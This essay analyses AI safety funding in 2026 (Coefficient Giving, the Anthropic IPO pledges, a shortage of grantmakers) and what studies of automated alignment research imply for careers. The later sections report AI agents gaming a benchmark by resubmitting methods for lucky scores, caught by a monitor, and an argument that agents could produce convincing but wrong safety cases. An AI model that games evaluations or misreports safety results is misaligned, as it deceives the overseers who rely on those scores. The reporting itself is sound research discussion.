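It takes money to hire managers and train junior staff, and donors have far more of it for AI safety than they had three years ago. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor's money alone. One of its managers says millions of dollars are sitting in accounts because there aren't enough staff to give them away, yet some good organisations in the field could still use more funding.

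### The funding record since 2022

In 2022, the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised grants to many organisations connected with effective altruism. FTX collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. Nonprofits that had relied on the grants didn't get them, and some that had already received money had to return it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). Returning a grant can be worse than never receiving it if the organisation has already hired people.

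The lean period became obvious in mid-2023. For years, grantmakers had mostly said that they had more than enough money for every alignment project they found promising. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported that this had reversed "within the past month or two". Its evidence was mostly word of mouth, but one new programme, Lightspeed Grants, had reportedly received far more applications than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, also came to regard money as one of its two main constraints, although it had enough for its best applications for some months. The supply of researchers can't have changed much in that time, so money replaced people as the binding constraint because donors had less to give.

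By a rough estimate from around then, the Long-Term Future Fund was spending about $5 million a year on AI safety and Coefficient Giving about $70 million. 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 at over $400 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who manages one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, forecast about $1 billion for 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He expected more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises.

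These sums may not cover the same kinds of work, but that is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold rise. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, the number of people in the field would have risen by less than 80% over the same three years. His 2025 list has about 1,100 people, technical and non-technical. Employing all of them at $300,000 each would cost $330 million a year, and Good Ventures' AI budget could cover three times that. The list leaves some people out, and grants also pay for computing, events and work in later years. Even so, total philanthropic funding no longer looks like the main limit on the field's size.

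### Company, government and university money

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, without money from philanthropists, and could afford much larger ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found there cost $1 million each per year, they would take less than 0.2% of a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic says the count is too low, and experiments on large models can cost more than the people who run them. But a company like this that limits the size of its safety team is choosing to spend the money on something else. In the same quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, and it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

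Governments spend much less on this research. McAleese's list has about 50 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose wages would come to $15 million a year at $300,000 each. The institute also makes grants to outside researchers, as does ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. The $100 million a year for the American centre is still a proposal in a draft bill.

Academic grants, like the academics themselves, are hard to count. The 130 people in university groups on McAleese's list would cost perhaps $20 million a year at $150,000 each. Some of that money comes from Coefficient Giving and other foundations, so adding it all to their totals would count part of it twice.

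For job seekers, the important difference between employers is who decides whether to fund a position. An AI company can expand its safety team without persuading an outside funder. Nonprofits and professors can't draw on that company's money, so a nonprofit usually needs a grantmaker to approve its plan, and a professor may need approval from a panel of other academics.

### The Anthropic pledges

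Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares in the company. However, in its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

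Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price was $83. The shares fell to $73.85 within a week and then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports. The founders together held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, and 80% of that would be about 1.35 billion.

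| Share price | When | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 | Last private funding round | $79 billion |
| $83 | Offer price, November 2026 | $112 billion |
| $73.85 | Low on 25 November | $100 billion |
| $122.18 | Record on 3 December | $165 billion |

The pledges therefore gained about $65 billion in value in eight days, which is a good reason not to plan around any particular figure. The table also assumes that the founders sold nothing in the offering. They could hardly sell so many shares at once without lowering the price.

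Lock-up agreements restrict the founders from selling shares for up to 365 days, or until about November 2027, and most other holders for up to 180 days, The Tech Portal reports. Exceptions include up to 10% of other employees' holdings, which they could sell from the first day. Keeping control of the company is not a good reason for founders to delay after the lock-up ends, because, as Sataua notes, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

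The pledges also include no set amount for AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children, and that charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. But a small fraction would be enough to change the field. One per cent of the pledges, valued at the December price, is $1.65 billion, more than Good Ventures' whole AI budget for 2026.

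In October, Anthropic promised at least 5% of its shares to a separate charitable fund of its own (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). That is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $104 billion at the December price. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, so alignment research may not get much of the money.

Donations from Anthropic's employees may matter more to them. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that, at around $95 a share, employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and the company could add about $53 billion by matching them. The company matches longer-serving employees' donations three to one. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of this money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective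 altruism, though these pledges, too, may not be kept.

Some employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which the donor recommends grants later. A donor can therefore complete a gift for tax purposes years before any researcher is paid. Somebody still has to decide where the money should go, and Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

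### Why money can sit unspent

A rough estimate from March 2026 puts the number of people who investigate and recommend AI safety grants at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide. Good Ventures' $1 billion a year alone would give each of them between $17 million and $33 million a year to allocate. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser says a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and could plausibly move more than $100 million. If donors wanted to spend $5 billion a year, the field would need about 167 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 50 at $100 million each.

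The amount varies because some grants take far more work than others. Renewing a successful organisation's grant can be quick. Assessing a proposal from a stranger takes longer, and creating a project that nobody has proposed takes longest. In this last kind of work, sometimes called active grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap, looks for a founder, persuades that person to leave another job, and helps the new organisation get started. Muehlhauser's examples of what is missing include a credible scorecard for AI companies and better technology for checking whether companies or countries keep their agreements.

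Coefficient Giving has moved staff towards this work because it expects powerful AI sooner and has had no good applications for many of the projects it wants. To free up staff time, it closed a public call for AI governance proposals. This didn't directly affect most alignment researchers, but it shows that a funder's budget can grow while some applicants find it harder to apply. Staff who would have read a good application may now be looking for founders instead.

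Muehlhauser acknowledges that founders are scarce too, but argues that grantmakers can find more by searching longer, and that much of his organisation's success has come from people outside its networks. If he is right, more grantmakers would relieve both shortages. But one commenter with experience of starting organisations suspected that good founders are rare and already busy, in which case longer searches would mostly produce refusals.

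He also claims that $30 million would sit idle without a new grantmaker, but he says the money would usually wait another year, which is less costly than losing it. If the value of a dollar to AI safety falls by 10% during that year, waiting costs the equivalent of $3 million. If it falls by 30%, the cost is $9 million. The loss is much larger if the backlog keeps growing, because money that can't go out this year may not go out next year either. Jeff Kaufman, a researcher who wrote about the expected wave of donations, reasoned similarly about his own giving. If charities will have much more money next year, an extra dollar helps them more now.

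### Five organisations that could use $10 million

The blogger Scott Alexander couldn't see how a funder could have idle money while good organisations wanted more. In May 2026, in a reply to Muehlhauser, he named five that he thought could each use an extra $10 million to do some good: Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; METR; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He said he hadn't thought hard about the list and offered it only to show that such organisations exist.

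Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which temporarily hires people who know the field, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars, partly because an organisation seems good and is short of money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it doesn't and the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

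Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave several reasons why a good one might still lack money. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's threshold for returns. It may have found a new use for money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to reassess it. Or it may be waiting for a review. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the previous year.

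After FTX's collapse, it makes sense for organisations to seek a wider range of donors. A funder that provides 90% of an organisation's budget can close it by changing its mind. Such an organisation can lack other funding even when its main funder has plenty of money. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wouldn't solve that problem, but hiring more at other funders might.

The return threshold is harder to defend if money is sitting idle. Suppose a grant has to do 10 units of good per $1 million to meet the threshold, and an organisation offers 8. Giving it $10 million now would do 80 units of good. Waiting a year and then spending the money at the threshold would do 100 units, minus whatever is lost through the delay. If the delay reduces the good each dollar does by 10%, waiting produces 90 units and the funder is right to wait. If the reduction is 30%, waiting produces only 70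 and the organisation should get the money now. A funder that expects powerful AI within a few years probably loses more by waiting, and so has less reason to insist on the threshold.

A queue of organisations waiting for review is the clearest evidence for Muehlhauser's side. If an organisation would pass a review but nobody has time to do one, another grantmaker can help in a way that more money cannot. But he also said his team's new recruits would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, so they may not shorten the queue much. The organisations in it could then be waiting because he thinks new projects are worth more.

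Alexander's argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund overlooks the possibility that its quick decisions work partly because another funder has already made a slow one. Muehlhauser said that many of the fund's grantees had already received money from Coefficient Giving. If so, that would be a reason to make quick top-up grants to familiar organisations and investigate new ones carefully. It would also help if the two funders shared information, as another participant suggested, so that the smaller fund knew whether Coefficient Giving had rejected an organisation or hadn't yet considered it.

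### Are 28 workers per grantmaker too few?

Marcus Abramovitch questioned the shortage of grantmakers in the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people in the field in 2026 and put the number of grantmakers at about 50, or one for every 28 workers. With an average of ten people per organisation, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. He expected a grantmaker to be able to handle many more, especially since many grants are renewals and many workers are at companies or in government and don't need grants.

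A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, thought the ratio wasn't very informative. They thought the 1,400 was probably too low, and that grantmakers should be compared with the people who could work in AI safety if funded. They added that grantmakers also bring new people into the field and use renewals to improve plans or help with key hires. Abramovitch replied that at a ratio of one to one, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do other work, so the ratio must matter to some extent. He also argued that if the field is short of good projects, grantmakers might do more good by leaving to run some.

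He is right that an extreme ratio would be informative, but 28 isn't extreme enough to settle anything. The ratio is an average, and the dispute is about what the next grantmaker would add. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,500 hours a year for grants, a renewal takes 25 hours and moves $2 million, and starting a new organisation takes 375 hours and moves $1 million. A grantmaker who does only renewals can make 60 a year and move $120 million, while one who only starts organisations can start four and move $4 million. The first looks thirty times as productive, but most of the renewals would probably have gone ahead eventually without that person, and the four organisations might never have existed without the second.

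If the same grantmaker spends 60% of those hours on new organisations and the rest on renewals, the total is about $50 million, 95% of it in renewals. All these numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the amount of money moved is a poor way to compare grantmaking with research. A physicist choosing between the two careers needs to know how many projects would not have happened, or would have happened much later, without one more grantmaker, and Muehlhauser's $30 million figure doesn't measure that.

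One participant thought that fields such as space technology have far more workers per grantmaker than AI safety does, even with 75-page applications that only specialists can judge. Funders there often pay outside experts to review proposals part-time. AI safety funders could do more of this, though many of the best reviewers work at AI companies, compete with the applicants or already supervise several juniors.

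Funders can also make more grants with the same staff by investigating each one less, but some of the additional grants would be bad. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, said in June 2026 that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less than they had a year earlier. Critics of quick decisions can point to Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which one participant called fairly terrible in hindsight.

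### Do funders start good projects?

If new grantmakers will mostly do active grantmaking, the case for hiring them depends on whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher made this argument in July 2026. He thought the field had lots of money and few strong applicants at the time, so it wasn't obvious that funders needed more staff to read applications. He said funders might do better to stop hiring and let their people do research or run organisations, unless they could create good projects themselves.

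Scher expected this to be hard, because in his experience most field-building is. He wanted much more evidence of past success before he would consider joining, and thought ordinary field-building might be a better use of the money. Muehlhauser had written of "strong success", but hadn't listed the projects or said how often attempts failed. Some successes may be confidential, for example because they involve governments or people who haven't left their jobs yet, but outsiders still can't estimate the success rate.

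In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, which shows how valuable an early grant can be. The students already had the idea, so MATS is better evidence for backing small, unproven teams than for inventing a project and recruiting someone to lead it, which takes longer than reading a team's proposal.

A fair test would have to include failures. If a funder approaches 20 possible founders, six start an organisation and two of those do well, the public will hear about the two. The 14 who said no produce no organisation to count, but the grantmaker spent time on them too. Coefficient Giving could publish anonymised figures on how many searches it has started, how many led to an organisation, what each search cost, and how many of the organisations later attracted other donors. A mathematician or engineer considering a grantmaking job could then judge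 whether another person searching for founders would help.

One person who replied to Scher named several organisations that might count as successes, but thought the question was unresolved. The same person noted that venture capitalists' experience might suggest scepticism, because they mostly choose among companies that founders bring to them, even though they would profit greatly from inventing good ones themselves.

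### Over 1,500 applications

In May, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had received too few applications. An unsuccessful applicant objected in June, posting a rejection letter in which the organisation said it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. If it hired ten people, fewer than 0.7% of applicants would get a job.

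Both statements can be true. The letter covered grantmaking and generalist roles, and it mentioned biosecurity as well as AI safety. Many applications may have come in after the deadline moved, and 1,500 applications can include few from people who know the field well. According to the letter, successful candidates stood out for their experience in AI safety or a similar field, the projects they proposed to fund, and their clear reasoning about uncertainty in a short written test. But saying publicly that there were too few applications, without saying what kind of applicant was missing, was bound to attract people who had little chance.

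Alexander had warned about this a month earlier. He had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed six or more years of experience, and said he no longer encouraged friends to apply after appeals like Muehlhauser's. Muehlhauser disagreed that they needed so much experience. He said generalist roles often suit new graduates, and named four colleagues who had joined at about that stage and moved a lot of money within 18 months. Another participant replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell agreed that grantmakers needn't be senior, but said senior people were much scarcer and that being bright and young wasn't enough.

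Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving sometimes hires the runner-up for a grantmaking job, but often finds too few people above its bar and won't go below it, partly because managers' time is scarce. Several critics thought this was too weak a reason to leave millions unspent, and one suggested hiring more managers. Scarce management time thus contributes to the shortage of grantmakers as well as the shortage of research jobs.

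The value lost through delay matters for hiring as well as for grants. If a grantmaker slightly below the bar made grants 15% less valuable than the usual ones, hiring that person would still be better than letting the money wait if it lost 30% of its value in the meantime, but worse if it lost only 10%. Salary and training matter little when the sums are this large, but a manager's time may matter a lot. If a weak recruit took up enough of a manager's time to delay another $30 million, the advantage of hiring would disappear.

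A cheaper experiment would be to let more people start with very small grants or part-time work, and then give the best of them larger budgets, as Peter Slattery suggested. If Coefficient Giving let 20 applicants who had narrowly missed a job distribute $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million, or 1% of Good Ventures' AI budget for 2026. After a year or two, Coefficient Giving could compare their grants with those of its own staff to find out whether its hiring bar had been too high. The 20 would need supervision, but less than employees do, because each could do only limited damage.

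### Where money still runs short

Some people may still have too little money. To show a real funding gap, one has to find work that would go ahead if somebody paid for it and that doesn't also need a scarce supervisor or grantmaker. The evidence for such work is patchy.

An anonymous applicant in the same discussion says fellowships tell people that money limits their places. The case of MATS makes that explanation hard to accept without figures. Twelve weeks of stipends for all 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list would have cost about $1.2 million, before housing, meals and computing. Coefficient Giving could easily have paid several times that, so mentors' time or MATS's own capacity was probably the tighter limit. Money may still limit smaller programmes without a well-known funder.

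Money is more likely to be the constraint where a group has good questions but can't afford the computing power to test them on large enough models. Anthropic gives each of its fellows about $15,000 of computing a month. A professor who wanted to match this for five PhD students would need $900,000 a year, which is a lot for a university group. The students and their supervisor are already there, so more money would lead directly to more experiments. It isn't clear how many groups are in this situation, and some alignment research, especially theory, needs hardly any computing.

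Independent researchers struggle to get funding partly because there are too few grantmakers. One participant pointed out that much of the legal and administrative work on a grant is the same whatever its size. If every grant takes 20 hours, a grantmaker who works 1,500 hours a year can make 75 grants. These would total $3.75 million at $50,000 each, or $150 million at $2 million each. A funder with more money than time will therefore prefer large grants, and a researcher who needs $50,000 to finish a project may find nobody to ask, even when donors have more than they can spend. Funders could avoid this by giving a university or a fellowship a lump sum to divide into small grants.

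Some work lacks money because the main funder doesn't want to support it. Muehlhauser's return threshold excludes some of it, and donors may have their own preferences. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving may simply think the campaign is a bad idea, so a refusal is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says it is reasonable to suspect that such groups won't get much of the Anthropic money either. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said that it held a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked for other funders to correct its blind spots.

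Researchers whose approach to alignment doesn't convince Coefficient Giving have few other funders to apply to, and the MATS interviewers had already found funders turning away capable independent researchers with speculative agendas. More money from Coefficient Giving wouldn't help these researchers unless its judgement changed, but a new donor with different views might, even with a much smaller budget.

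Organisations that evaluate AI companies face a stricter limit. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or the people it works with directly on major decisions about managing risk. This rules out the Anthropic founders while they run the company. METR says it has been even stricter in practice, and it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Other organisations have looser rules or no published ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Researchers who want to check those companies' claims from outside therefore depend on a smaller group of donors than the one behind the headline figures.

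## Will AI that does research change which people are needed?

Someone who starts training now will look for a permanent job in one to six years, and by then AI may do much of what junior researchers do today. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that, within two to five years, AI would reduce their need for juniors to carry out technical work and increase their need for people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

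Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and could build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix. Juniors tended to accept the code, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

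These are impressions, and MATS didn't measure productivity. The interviewees were mostly team leads, founders and hiring managers, so senior people were predicting that skills like their own would become more valuable. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 provide more direct evidence. Both tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on research tasks, and it did very well in one and badly in the other.

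### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), described an agent that reduced some failures of this kind with little human help.

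Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short description of a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's results and code. Another copy of Claude reviewed the code before it ran to block methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

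Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. They then took the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does badly on one benchmark. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an overall score of 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

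The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

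Anthropic says it sees this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents scored about 150 methods per failure and learned from each one. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the best method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations too high by luck, compared with about one for the best of four human ideas. In its summary, Anthropic reports an average result on deception of 85% of the gap for the agents and 20% for the human proposals, but it also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

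Chen and colleagues first titled their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title includes "well-characterized", which is more accurate because the agents needed good benchmarks. In a side experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. They closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others that measured the same failure, the winning method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Choosing the sets of benchmarks for the main experiment was a large part of the research, and people did it.

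### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 of Claude credit, GPUs and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both rejections.

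The agents did essentially all the engineering. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the team had to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents. The original authors liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when early experiments didn't settle the question. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests, and then argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both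 finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better in that time. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the papers seem to have been bad enough that these problems don't matter much. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own reviewers never accepted them.

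Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found more realistic data. They plan to test newer models, and the results from Opus 4.8 may not still hold by the time a student now choosing a degree graduates.

### What the agents could and couldn't do

Since both studies used the same model, the difference between their results probably comes mostly from the tasks.

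| Part of the job | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People did it | People did it |
| Deciding what would count as success | People chose the benchmarks | Agents did it badly |
| Proposing first ideas | Agents did it well | Agents did it fairly well |
| Programming and running experiments | Agents did it well | Agents did it well |
| Knowing when to abandon an approach | Scores made this easy | Agents did it badly |

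Neither study asked an agent to choose a research question, so they can't show whether people are still needed for that. They suggest that some of what employers call research taste is less safe from automation than it sounds. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the human literature, so this doesn't mean that human ideas are useless. An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that agents improved faster when each received a different starting direction. AI may therefore soon be able to pick a promising method for a problem that already has a good measure of success, but noticing that the measure tracks the wrong thing seems harder to automate.

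### If judgement becomes scarcer

Suppose a researcher spends 80 hours of a project on programming and running experiments, and 20 hours on judgement, meaning choosing the experiments and checking the results. Someone twice as fast at programming and running experiments would save 40 hours, and someone twice as fast at judgement would save 10. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 8, the project takes 28 hours. Being twice as fast at programming and running experiments then saves only 4 hours, while being twice as fast at judgement still saves 10, more than a third of the total. This is the strongest argument for the employers' forecast.

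Agents also produce more work to check. Chen and colleagues had 1,601 methods, too many for a person to rerun. A monitor found cheating in 39 of them, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even honest agents could make important mistakes that nobody catches, because many alignment tasks have no clear test of success. The agents could then produce a convincing but wrong case that a new model is safe, and developers would trust a model that they hadn't aligned.

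This prediction assumes that AI will improve more slowly at checking research than at doing it. There is already some evidence against that, because the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the human experts' criticisms. However, they mixed these with minor complaints, and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the stricter reviewers would recognise a good one. If agents learned to act on such reviews, and the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, judgement would look much less scarce.

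The number of people with good judgement could also fall. People usually learn judgement by carrying out other people's projects and seeing what goes wrong. If employers hire half as many juniors because agents do that work, a few years later they will have about half as many people ready to supervise.

### If computing power replaces labour

Wen and colleagues describe their agents as a system that "turns compute into alignment progress". They had the agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which resembles the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Nine agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 an hour. A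 researcher who costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $150 an hour, nearly seven times as much.

If that held for most alignment research, money would matter more. In the earlier example of a field with 600 researchers and $120 million of other spending, one more researcher added 0.117% to output and another $300,000 added 0.075%. If agents changed the exponents on researchers and other spending from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, one more researcher would add 0.067% and another $300,000 would add 0.15%. The field's main shortage would shift from people to money, even though its headcount and budget had not changed.

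*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, calls on funders to prepare for automated safety research. The first grant might be $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If a graph of safety against spending looked good enough, the funder would quickly give another $14 million, and then $108 million, of which $100 million would go to running the AI agents. Such grants would suit a funder with a lot of money and few grantmakers, if somebody could judge the graph.

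The prediction depends on the scores continuing to reflect real safety as spending rises, and the evidence for that is mixed. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran a simulated audit on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. A method from the middle achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement on prompt injection, and for deception the middle method did about as well as the winner. These results suggest that much of the later search produced little improvement on the audit, though with only four methods tested for each failure, they can't rule out slow gains.

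Results on production models are mixed too. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 spent those hours optimising its score on the same kind of audit that was used to measure the gap.

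The strongest evidence against this prediction would be a tenfold increase in computing that barely improves results on tests the agents haven't seen. It would also count against the prediction if organisations had plenty of money for agents but their projects still waited for staff. METR, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, the list would take between four and eight years. If METR could pay for agents to do these projects, it would have much less need to hire. The Apollo author is also doubtful about conceptual research, because current models seem to produce an answer without much searching for a good one.

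### If the useful period is short

In the same podcast, recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd cited forecasters who saw a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Anyone who believes that human research will stop mattering soon afterwards has a reason to contribute immediately.

Suppose there is a constant chance *q* each year that human research stops being useful. If a person trains for *T* years and produces nothing in that time, the training is worthwhile only if they then produce at least 1/(1 − *q*)^*T* times as much per year as they would have by starting work at once.

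| Chance per year that human research stops being useful | One year of training | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.05 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 5.95 |

Clark's 60% is equivalent to a little under 30% a year. At that rate, two years of training must double a person's output to be worthwhile, and five years must multiply it by six. These thresholds are lower for people who do useful research while they train, as in the earlier PhD example.

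But Clark predicted that AI would automate AI research, and alignment researchers might remain useful after that, especially if judgement becomes scarcer. The calculation also works only if an untrained person can contribute now. Most newcomers can't do much until somebody hires or supervises them, and they lose little by spending a year becoming good enough to be taken on. The argument applies better to experienced engineers and researchers, who could do useful work within months.

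Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. He describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades, and points out that a new graduate has much less influence now than a senior official. The official should probably use that influence soon, while the graduate may gain more by planning for a later date.

He also warns against assuming that automating part of a job removes the need for people. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when smartphones let customers bank online. Cheaper experiments could likewise create more work for people in alignment until AI can do the whole job, but the rise might last much less than 20 years. The case for rushing would be much weaker if several more generations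 of models still failed on open-ended questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used.

### What to train for

Nguyen's criticism should encourage people who are strong in theory, because the agent made a logical mistake when it tried a few signals and concluded that none could work. Mathematicians learn to notice such mistakes, and alignment research needs people who can say what an experiment would establish before anyone runs it. Chen and colleagues also want ways to estimate the rate of very rare failures accurately enough for agents to reduce them, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's work.

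Proving theorems may be less secure work. Agents could take it over early because a proof is easier to check than a research direction. Deciding which theorems would matter will probably remain a human job for longer. Theorists still need some experience with experiments, but they can now get it faster by having agents write most of the code, as long as they learn enough to recognise a badly designed test.

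For someone strong in implementation, writing code quickly is the skill most at risk from automation. Building good tests looks safer. One way to practise is to take an improvement that an agent has found, write two new tests of the same behaviour, and check whether the improvement holds on them. In the prompt-injection experiment, this would have shown that a change with a 71% gain on one benchmark barely helped on the others. An employer would also learn more from this exercise than from another reproduced paper.

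Timing matters more for implementers than for theorists. An engineer who can get a job running experiments now should probably take it, and use it to learn judgement from the people who choose the experiments. Someone who would need three years of training to qualify for the same job should spend more of that time learning to design and check research, because employers expect to need less help running experiments by then.
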